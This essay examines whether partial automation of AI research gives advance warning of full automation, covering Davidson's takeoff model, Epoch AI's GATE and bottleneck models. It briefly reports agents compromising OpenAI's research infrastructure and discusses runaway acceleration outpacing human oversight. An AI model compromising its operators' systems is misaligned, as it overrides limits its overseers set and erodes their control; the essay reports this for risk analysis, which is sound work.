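# Does partial automation of AI research give advance warning of full automation?

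## What partial and full automation of AI research mean, and what counts as a warning

AI research is the work of building better artificial intelligence systems, from choosing ideas and writing code to running experiments and judging results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a growing part, and the leading companies want them to do far more. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI could do the whole job, progress in AI would no longer depend on the working hours of a few thousand skilled people, and it might be many times faster. The companies, the governments that regulate them and the bodies that would verify an agreement to slow down would all want to know in advance if this was near. If the part of the work that AI does grows step by step, its growth might show how far off full automation is.

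### One project, from idea to trained model

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would reason better if it practised on easy problems before hard ones. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of research tasks by the AI trends group Epoch AI, divides the work that follows into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

AI research starts with deciding which ideas to pursue, because there isn't enough computing power for all of them. People still do most of this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) by type of work, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it.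 But AI has some ability to make these decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of its Claude models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

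The researcher then turns the hunch into a test by deciding how to rank problems by difficulty, which ordinary training method to compare against, and what score would count as success. Once a person has fixed the goal, AI can do much of this. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. On a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

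Building the experiment means writing a program that sorts the problems, changing the training software, and putting together a set of test questions. AI now writes most of the code (more than 80% of what Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026), while people direct and review. The team then trains a few small models, some on sorted problems and some on shuffled ones, and watches for crashes. Agents are good at fixing crashes. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting, work that would normally take a person two or three days. The largest training runs are harder. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that monitoring these runs takes rules of thumb and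 intervening on the fly, and that data on how well AI helps remain limited.

Agents plot the scores and look for patterns across runs. A human researcher decides whether to trust an improvement of a point or two, and whether an effect in small models will also appear in a large one. The researcher then writes up the finding for the people who control the company's main training run. If they are convinced, they add the new method to that run, which can take three months or more and produces a new model.

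OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached the "research intern" stage, in which people direct the work but can hand a system a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still steer the agents heavily. In the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

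### Partial automation, full automation and the feedback loop

The project above is an example of partial automation, in which AI does some research tasks but the work still needs people for the rest. Full automation means that AI can do every research task, so progress no longer needs human researchers. Since this definition is about ability, a company could reach full automation and still keep people in the process, by choice or because the law required it.

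The automated share is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Measuring it requires a list of tasks and a rule for when AI counts as able to do one, and neither is obvious. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks and grades each from 0 to 5, where 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large chunks under close human direction, and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Anthropic estimates the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which it put at 26% for August 2026. The list of tasks will also change as the work does. Epoch AI notes that AI systems doing research may not need to write memos if they can communicate with each other in other ways, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that people may spend more of their time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

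Research capacity is the output of people and AI together, as a multiple of what the people alone would produce. Speed-up is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI's help. A company can raise its research capacity much more than its speed-up, because progress also needs computing power for experiments and time for long training runs, and faster staff do not add to either. Estimates differ on how much a gain in research capacity speeds up progress. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it then observed among its staff. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls that far too high and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

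In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside estimate of the pace itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's improvement on well-defined tasks was roughly twice its own earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A speed-up in the strict sense would instead compare Anthropic's pace with what it would be if AI gave no help. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

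Growth in the automated share of AI research matters beyond office productivity because it drives a feedback loop. Each new model works on the next project, often before the public sees it. It does more of the steps, and does them faster, so a better model follows sooner and can do more steps again. Older technologies have similar loops, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI differs in how much it would contribute to its own next generation. The paper also stresses that software improvements feed back faster, because a company can use an improved program in its research almost at once, whereas a better chip has to wait years for factories.

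Under partial automation, people still choose the problems and review the output in every research cycle, and they can become the slowest part of it. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Under full automation, the length of a cycle would depend on computing power and how long experiments take. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how large the automated workforce could be at that stage. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan, Winter and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would take about as much computing power to run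 as today's, and it doesn't consider whether enough would be left for experiments. Diminishing returns could also slow the cycle, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Full automation matters because AI progress could outpace people's ability to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. Automated researchers would produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, while fewer people would have the hands-on knowledge to review them. A fault in one model could then pass into its successors before anyone noticed.

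### What counts as a warning

A river gauge makes the idea exact. High water takes nine hours to travel from the gauge to a town, and the town needs six hours to move its people to higher ground. The gauge gives the town a warning if three conditions hold:

- A signal exists: the reading rises ahead of a flood and stays lower when no flood is coming.
- Someone able to act, here whoever can order the evacuation, can read the signal.
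- The warning time exceeds the response time.

Warning time is the time between a signal that the relevant actor can read and the event it signals. Response time is the time that actor then needs to put an effective measure in place. A signal is a warning for an actor only if it leaves enough time to respond. With a telephone line from the gauge, the town has nine hours and needs six, so it has a warning. Suppose instead that there is no line, and a miller upstream sees the water rise and walks four hours to bring the news. The town then has only five hours, so the news is not a warning for the town. The same news is a warning for a farmer on the edge of town who needs one hour to move some cattle. A town that has enough time but ignores the gauge has still had a warning.

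AI companies choose a level of capability that should serve as an early warning, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached it, even for people with good access to the evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

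A definition of warning must also specify the event being warned of. If a dam threatens a town, that event is the dam breaking. Nobody can hold the water back after that, though people downstream may still have hours to get out. In AI research, the equivalent decisive point is either full automation or an earlier point at which acceleration sustains itself while people still do some of the work. Epoch AI and METR both take the earlier possibility seriously. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

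The water reaching the houses corresponds to the final effects, which are far more capable systems and what they do to security, work and political power. These would come after the decisive point. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate one such lag, assuming that research is fully automated, that past estimates of the returns to research effort still hold, and that no other bottleneck appears. Better software alone now doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. In their model, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months and bring progress to more than ten times today's pace. Many effects outside the laboratory would take longer still, because learning what a drug does to people over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the researcher.

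Measures to control the acceleration have to be in place by the decisive point, while measures to help society adapt may not be needed until the effects arrive. Even the later deadline leaves less time than it seems to, because Chan, Winter and colleagues expect legal, institutional and physical safeguards to take years to set up.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that partial automation gives advance warning of full automation depends on five premises. If any one is false, the argument fails, although some other sign, such as a serious accident, might still give warning. Three of the five concern whether a signal exists, because the share of research tasks that AI has automated indicates the approach of full automation much less directly than a river's height indicates a coming flood.

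1. The automated share rises gradually. AI takes over research tasks a few at a time, over a period long enough to follow, and does not jump from a modest share to all of them.

2. People can measure the rise. They have a usable list of tasks, or some stand-in for it, and can tell how much of the work AI is able to do. OpenAI describes the practical difficulty: the amount of code that its teams produce is easy to count and hard to interpret, while the rate at which agents succeed at real research tasks would be more useful and is complex to develop and validate.

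3. The measure shows how near the decisive point is. Knowing that AI does half the tasks helps only someone who also knows roughly how long the other half will take, or which of them matter. Experts disagree about this. At a workshop that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025, participants' forecasts rested on such different assumptions about how AI research works that new data might not settle which was right.

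4. Those who must act see the measure. For a company this may mean its own records. For a regulator or a verification body it means that the figures leave the company, and Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies that are automating their research.

5. The time left exceeds their response time. The premise has to hold for each actor separately, and response times differ enormously. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, for a time, after it discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Arms-control treaties are at the other extreme: as Anthropic notes, states took decades to build the infrastructure and the trust that verification required.

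## The compute-centric model and its ramp of several years

The most detailed case that the automated share would rise gradually is a forecasting model that Tom Davidson built in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It estimates the time between AI that can do a fifth of human cognitive work and AI that can do all of it, a period Davidson calls takeoff. His central estimate was about three years. The model treats progress as a distance that developers cover at a certain speed. Much of the three-year figure comes from the inputs he chose, which matters to anyone who hopes to use those years as a warning.

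### From computing power to automated tasks

Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of simple arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer steps, and Davidson combines the two effects in one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If the algorithms of 2025 get as much out of one FLOP as those of 2020 got out of ten, a FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. The physical side depends on how much money a company spends and how much computation a dollar buys, so:

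effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The rest of the model depends on the assumption that AI trained with more effective compute can do more tasks, and that some amount would be enough for every task, even with the ideas of 2020. New ideas only reduce the amount needed. Davidson took the amount for 2020 ideas from an earlier Open Philanthropy study by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated it by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. His middle value was 10^36 FLOP, hundreds of billions of times more than the largest training run at the time.

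Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the work with the wrench. The model weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if the switch would be profitable, organisations could make it within a year by treating it as a priority, and there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task.

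The key number is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of these tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. At 5%, AI might have only a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

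### Distance divided by speed

Takeoff time is roughly the gap divided by the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training run, with both measured in orders of magnitude. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by 1.2 orders a year (about sixteenfold), takeoff lasts 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3 years. Halving the gap to two orders and doubling growth to 2.4 orders a year shortens takeoff to 2 ÷ 2.4 years, or ten months.

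A gap of two orders of magnitude is well within Davidson's range. A speed of 2.4 orders a year is slightly above what he considered. In a companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold (0.7 orders) a year during takeoff and thought a hundredfold (2 orders) possible. The table gives the length of takeoff in years for a wider set of cases.

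| Gap (orders of magnitude) | 0.5 orders a year | 1.2 orders a year | 2.4 orders a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 16 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The division is approximate, because small gaps take less time to cross than the table shows. A company can cover the first order of magnitude or so by putting a larger share of the world's existing chips into one training run. Davidson estimated that crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two to three years without any help from AI, compared with four in the table.

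Davidson first estimated how fast effective training compute would grow without AI's help. He assumed that once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, investors would recognize how much it could earn. Companies would then use a fast-growing share of the world's AI chips for their largest training run, and spending on chips, chip research and software research would all rise faster. He estimated the returns to research from past data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, and the equivalent figure for software was about 1.25. Together, these assumptions gave growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, falling to 0.4 once the largest run could take no bigger share of the chips. At that pace, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. A fuller simulation that included more of the delays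 gave twelve years.

Davidson then added the effects of AI's own work to the model. As AI takes over tasks in software and chip research, more research gets done each year. As it takes over tasks elsewhere, the economy grows and has more to spend on training. If AI can do half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and research output at least doubles. For an automated share *a*, output is multiplied by at least 1/(1 − *a*). The multiple can be several times larger, depending on how much the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. This feedback shortened the twelve years to five.

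A small calculation by Davidson reproduces most of that effect. In it, *x* is the fraction of tasks that still need people, and progress runs at a speed of 1/*x*, so it is at normal speed when people do everything, twice as fast when they do half, and ten times as fast when they do a tenth. Takeoff begins at *x* = 0.8. At constant speed, *x* would take 0.8 units of time to fall to zero. At a speed of 1/*x*, it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times less.

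The same formula gives the time to any intermediate point, and by its results the automated share is a poor guide to how much time is left. Going from 20% to 60% takes 0.24 units, while going from 60% to 100% takes 0.08. In a five-year takeoff, AI would pass 60% after three years and nine months and reach 100% fifteen months later. Someone who expected the second half to take as long as the first would overestimate the remaining time by two and a half years.

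### The simulated takeoff and the date of 2045

Davidson was unsure of nearly every input, so he ran the model 10,000 times, each time with random values from ranges he thought plausible. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years for the online version, counting only runs that reach full automation before 2100. His written summary gives a median of 2.9 years. The spread matters more than the difference between these medians. In the summary, a tenth of the runs take 0.8 years or less and another tenth take 12.5 years or more.

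The online version also gives a median date of 2045 for AI that can do all cognitive work. That date is now outdated because it reflects the state of AI when Davidson wrote and some deliberately cautious inputs. One was that software for training such AI would double in efficiency only every two and a half years. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan, Winter and colleagues give, software alone now adds 0.8 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute. Newer forecasts start from evidence like this.

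The date of full automation still matters because the length of takeoff changes with it. Davidson reran the simulation with a much lower compute requirement for full automation, around 10^31 FLOP. In his summary, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. The compute gap between partial and full automation can't be larger than the total increase needed to get from today's largest training run to full automation, so a lower requirement also limits the gap. It also leaves more room to speed up by spending more. Within this model, evidence that full automation is easier than Davidson thought is also evidence for less warning time.

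### How much of the ramp is an assumption

The model calculates the length of the ramp from a guess about the gap. It includes no independent evidence that AI would take several years to get from 20% to 100%, so its estimate can be no more reliable than that guess.

Davidson described his evidence for the guess as weak, and different parts of it imply gaps of different sizes. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might separate 20% from 100%, which would be a gap of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. If that relationship held for a brain ten times larger, which Davidson calls extrapolating heroically, the increase would add 120 points. That seems enough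 to cross the gap, and a tenfold increase in brain size corresponds to about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

The comparison with brains puts ability on a single scale. But AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so a system with a few great strengths might do 20% of tasks long before any system could do the rest. Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating everything. If AI takes over research tasks in the same way, even a high automated share would be weak evidence about the remaining tasks.

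The way jobs are organised suggests the opposite. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and each job is designed for one person who knows the whole context. AI that could take over a fifth of the work without years of reorganisation may need to be almost good enough to take over all of it, in which case partial automation would come only shortly before full automation. Davidson's four orders of magnitude are a compromise among these considerations, and anyone who finds one of them much more convincing than the others should expect a shorter or longer ramp.

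The shape of the ramp is also an assumption. Davidson estimated the effective compute needed for 20% and for 100% automation and interpolated between them. AI in the model therefore cannot stay at 40% for years and then jump to 100%. The closest it can come is a narrow gap between the two compute estimates. Outside the model, he put about 6% on a real jump in AI progress around the human level, meaning more than ten years' progress at once, and he adjusted his own forecast for it by hand. A smooth ramp could still be short, and leaving such jumps aside, he gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year.

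The online model also assumes a link between the hardest and easiest tasks that is hard to see without reading the code. The user enters the training requirement for AI that can do 100% of tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%, and a formula calculates the requirement for every other level. Suppose someone learns that the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder to automate than Davidson thought, and learns nothing new about the 20% mark. The user enters 10^39 FLOP in place of 10^36 and widens the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, which leaves the 20% requirement at 10^32. The formula then cuts the compute needed to train AI that can do 5% of tasks by a factor of about twelve. Investors wake up about two and a half years earlier, because the model ties their wake-up to the 6% mark. Rewriting the code so that the easy tasks keep their old requirements makes takeoff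 in this scenario last 11 years instead of about 8.6.

Davidson defends the link by arguing that if tasks lie close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably lie close together below it too. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but it doesn't cover a discovery about only the hardest tasks, such as that they need a more expensive kind of training. The formula also conflicts with his stated expectation that the stretch from 1% to 20% would be at least roughly as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%. The code makes it less than half as wide.

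A second group of objections concerns the general lessons that Davidson drew from the model. One lesson was that if the difficulty of full automation is fixed, a slower takeoff means that full automation comes earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner. This follows if a user widens the gap and changes no other input. But whatever slows takeoff in the real world may change other inputs too. For example, if takeoff is slow because companies find AI hard to fit into their work, the tasks left to people may hold up research more, and companies may not want models that are expensive to run. When a user enters all these changes together, the model gives a slower takeoff and a later date for full automation.

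Another of his lessons was that takeoff would not last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to develop. But the model's only inputs are software and computing power, so it leaves out data. Good training data for the later tasks might be scarce, early returns might disappoint, and investors might pull back. The ramp could then be long even if full automation needed only a modest amount of computing power. The simulation gives no reason to reject this scenario, because none of its 10,000 runs could include it.

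The list of tasks is also fixed as of 2020, although automation creates new work. Davidson replied that users can allow for this by giving automated tasks less weight in the economy and including the new tasks in the requirement for full automation. The requirement then changes as new tasks appear, so to set it, a user must already have a view of which tasks will appear and how quickly. That is close to the question the model was supposed to answer.

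These objections don't establish that takeoff will be faster or slower than three years, but they limit what the simulation can show. Its 10,000 runs vary the inputs under the assumption that AI progress works as the equations describe. Davidson's evidence bears mostly on the values of the inputs, so that assumption needs separate evidence.

### What the 20% refers to

The 20% is a share of cognitive work in the whole economy, and AI research is a tiny part of that. It is probably also an easier part to automate, because AI has plenty of code to learn from, the work involves little handling of physical objects, and researchers know their own work better than anyone else's. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would have automated between 20% and 40% of the tasks in AI research, making research progress about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. He thought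 a larger effect was quite possible.

In the summary's simulation, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from 20% to 100% of the tasks in chip and software research, compared with 2.9 years for tasks across the economy. Davidson's own medians, after adjusting for the model's limitations, were five years and three. The research figure is longer because research reaches 20% before the economy does, so its count includes acceleration that has already happened when the economy's count begins. Research also reaches 100% earlier. A government that began counting when AI could do a fifth of the economy's work would find research automation already well under way, and could have much less than three years before AI research needed no people.

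The start of the ramp would also be hard to identify. The 20% refers to the share of tasks AI could readily do, whether or not anyone uses it for them, and Davidson acknowledged that this share would be hard to measure. From revenue, he estimated that AI in early 2023 could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it paid for labour, so 1% of the work would be worth about $0.5 trillion, while estimates of AI revenue ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. Revenue is a poor measure of ability, because a capable system that few companies have adopted earns little.

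Davidson expected the use of AI to lag far behind its abilities in most of the economy. He guessed that AI, if it remained under human control, would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, and workers and organisations who stand to lose would resist. Companies might also use their best systems to improve AI before selling them widely. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity, in which case economic statistics would have given hardly any warning.

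Davidson expected the use of AI in AI research to follow its ability fairly closely, because companies adopting it in their own research face less regulation and no wary customers. The share of AI research that AI does is therefore a better guide to the share it can do than the equivalent figures are for the rest of the economy.

### What Epoch AI's GATE model changes

In 2025 Epoch AI published a second model of this kind, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). It is mainly a model of economic growth, but it uses Davidson's rule for how quickly AI takes over tasks. According to the paper, the speed of automation depends primarily on the gap in effective compute.

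In GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, up to 100%. With the default settings the climb covers about six orders of magnitude, so each adds about 15 points. Epoch AI had only weak evidence for the length of the climb. It relied on the trend in training compute and on forecasts of what AI might automate over the next decade, and one of the sources it cited was Davidson's report. GATE is therefore not independent evidence for a gradual ramp. Epoch AI also advises users against making the climb shorter than the recommended range, because automation may then become "jumpy" and the program may struggle to find a solution. The recommended settings therefore leave out abrupt scenarios partly for computational reasons.

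GATE's main innovation is its treatment of investment. In Davidson's model, investors start rapidly increasing their AI spending at a fixed point. In GATE, a single planner for the whole economy looks ahead and decides each year how much to spend on chips, research and everything else. The cost of adding chips rises steeply with the pace of expansion, and a new chip factory takes about two years to build. Even so, the planner invests heavily long before AI earns much, because the eventual returns are so large. Investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level when the model came out.

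Real investors probably wouldn't behave like the model's planner, because AI companies compete with one another and nobody directs the world's savings. If they did, spending would be an earlier signal than the automated share. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, a result that Epoch AI itself called unrealistic.

GATE also leaves out AI doing research itself, the part of Davidson's model that matters most for research automation. In GATE, progress in software and chips depends on research spending, with no distinction between human and AI researchers. AI therefore speeds up research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it, which is slower than doing the research directly. A user can imitate automated research by raising the return on research spending, but must choose the strength of the effect in advance.

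With these settings, most tasks become automatable within two decades, and the economic gains arrive over roughly one decade. Epoch AI later tested a version with uncertain investors, research benefits that spill over to others, and workers who cannot easily change jobs. In this version, the world economy was still growing by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. The economics podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* cited a higher figure from the default scenario, 23% world growth in 2027. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a description of how the model's parts interact, not as precise predictions. Its review of 2025 listed calibration against real-world data as work still to do.

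GATE has an optional uncertainty setting that bears more directly on warning. In the basic model, the planner knows in advance how much automation each level of effective compute will bring. With uncertainty switched on, the planner starts with several possible curves, gives each a probability, and discards any that don't match the automation observed as training runs grow. The planner therefore learns from the automated share, but can't tell two curves apart until they separate. Suppose two curves agree up to today's level of compute, after which one levels off and the other continues to full automation. Both fit every observation so far, so their relative probabilities are the same as at the start.

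## Why the automated share can rise steadily while progress speeds up late

Davidson's model and GATE estimate how quickly AI could take over tasks. How much this would speed up AI research depends mostly on the tasks that people still have to do, so the pace of progress can rise only modestly until automation is nearly complete, and then steeply.

### Amdahl's law

If a computer program takes ten hours to run and an engineer makes nine of those hours instant, the program still takes one hour. It runs ten times faster, and no further work on the nine-hour part will help. Amdahl's law generalises this. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes instant, the whole runs at most 1/(1 − *f*) times faster. The limit is 2 times faster for 50%, 10 times for 90% and 100 times for 99%.

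Automating a small share of research barely speeds it up. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The time AI takes also limits the speedup. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the project runs 5.3 times faster, compared with 10 times faster if AI's part took no time.

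Amdahl's law uses the fraction of working time that is automated, whereas the automated share counts tasks. Suppose a project has 90 tasks that take an hour each and ten that take nine hours each. If AI can do all the short tasks, the automated share is 90%, but those tasks take up only half of the hours, so the project goes at most twice as fast.

Anthropic sees Amdahl's law in its own work, in code review and elsewhere. With AI's help, its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can follow up on.

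### Research capacity with a large AI workforce

Amdahl's law treats every task as indispensable, and it ignores the size of the AI workforce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a formula for research capacity that includes both:

capacity = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- α (alpha) is the automated share.
- L is the number of human researchers.
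- X is the AI workforce, expressed as the number of human researchers who would get as much done on the tasks that AI can do. It grows when the company runs AI on more chips or gets more work out of each chip.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At zero, every task is indispensable.

The formula assumes that the company divides people and AI among the tasks in the best possible way. The formula holds until the automated share reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, capacity is the sum of the two workforces, L + X.

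Suppose the human staff is 1, the AI workforce is equivalent to 1,000 times that staff, and the elasticity is 0.61. The power on X and L is then −0.64. Because this power is negative, a larger workforce has a smaller term in the sum at a given share of tasks. At an automated share of 50%, the AI term is 0.004 and the human term is 0.321. Raising their sum, 0.325, to the outer power of −1.56 gives a capacity of 5.8 times the human level. Doubling the AI workforce would add less than 1%, because people's time for the other half of the tasks limits capacity. At a share of 99%, the human term is only 0.0005 and the AI term is 0.012. The AI workforce is now the constraint, and doubling it would nearly double capacity.

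The table gives research capacity for AI workforces equivalent to 1,000 times and ten times the human staff. The second column is Amdahl's limit.

| Automated share | Amdahl's limit | AI workforce 1,000 times the staff | AI workforce 10 times the staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 52 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 207 | 11 |
| 95% | 20 | 515 | 11 |
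| 99% | 100 | 959 | 11 |

With the larger AI workforce, about four fifths of the eventual gain comes after the automated share passes 90%. With the smaller workforce, capacity levels off at 11 once the share reaches 91%. By then the company has spread its AI over so many tasks that each gets less work from AI than people could give it, so some researchers go back to helping with tasks that AI can do.

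Capacity in the 1,000-fold column is well above Amdahl's limit because an elasticity of 0.61 allows some substitution. A team that can run and analyse experiments with almost no effort can be less careful in choosing them. At an elasticity of zero, even an unlimited AI workforce would give exactly Amdahl's limits of 2, 10 and 100. Tadepalli took 0.61 from *GATE*, where it applies to work across the whole economy, and used a range from 0 to 0.83. Across that range, with the larger AI workforce, capacity runs from 2 to about 20 at a share of 50% and from 100 to 981 at a share of 99%.

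Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on any research field, from cancer drugs to software design, depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### From capacity to speed-up

A capacity of 207 would make AI progress less than 207 times faster, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Tadepalli represents this by raising capacity to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, chosen only for illustration, capacities of 5.8, 207 and 959 would make progress 2.4, 14 and 31 times faster. Even these figures may be too high, because a fixed power assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI argues that more researchers help only as far as a company can divide research into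 different useful tasks, since making the same discovery twice adds nothing.

Experiments also need computing power, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Suppose a ten-week project consists of four weeks of people's work and six weeks of waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, an unlimited supply of instant researchers would make the project only 1.7 times faster. The real effect would be larger if extra thought could replace some of the experiments. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used the records of four AI companies to estimate how far research labour can stand in for computing power. They found that labour and computing power were substitutes under one method of calculation, but that the companies needed both under the other.

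In July 2026, two researchers at METR reviewed the possible bottlenecks, including experiments, training data and the computing power for training and running AI. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What people do with the time they save

When some tasks are automated, people have more time for the rest, whereas Amdahl's law assumes they do those tasks exactly as before. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans retells a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%.

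Gans and Goldfarb model this effect in *O-Ring Automation* (January 2026). The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" in 1993 for work in which one bad part ruins the whole, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output in such work depends on the product of the tasks' qualities. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks. If AI takes over *k* of them, each remaining task gets *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours instead of *h*/*n*, and the model assumes that its quality rises in proportion to the time spent on it.

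Suppose a researcher splits a forty-hour week evenly among ten tasks, and AI can do any of them as well as the researcher does in four hours. Once AI does five tasks, the researcher can spend eight hours on each of the other five. Each is then done twice as well, and because these gains multiply, the output is 2^5, or 32, times as valuable. The multiple rises to 39 with six tasks automated, then falls to 25 with eight and 10 with nine. It falls because the researcher now spends so long on each remaining task that the AI, which only matches four hours of the researcher's work, would do it worse.

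The standard AI has to meet therefore rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. In this example, ignoring the cost of running AI, a company would hand over the ninth task only when AI's work was 2.5 times as good as the researcher's original work, and the tenth only when it was ten times as good. Research judgement surely doesn't improve tenfold with ten times the hours, so these numbers exaggerate the effect. But the rising standard could still keep people on the last few tasks long after AI had reached the level of an ordinary researcher. It would also make the last step a large one, because a company that no longer needs human hours can run as many copies of the research process as its chips allow.

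The share of tasks that AI does may move less smoothly than the share it could do. Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may need to automate several tasks together, even when the quality of AI improves gradually, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives a reason why companies might rush to automate a job's last tasks. A $10 million system that takes over the only task left in a job saves the whole wage, but the same system saves much less if the worker still has nineteen other tasks.

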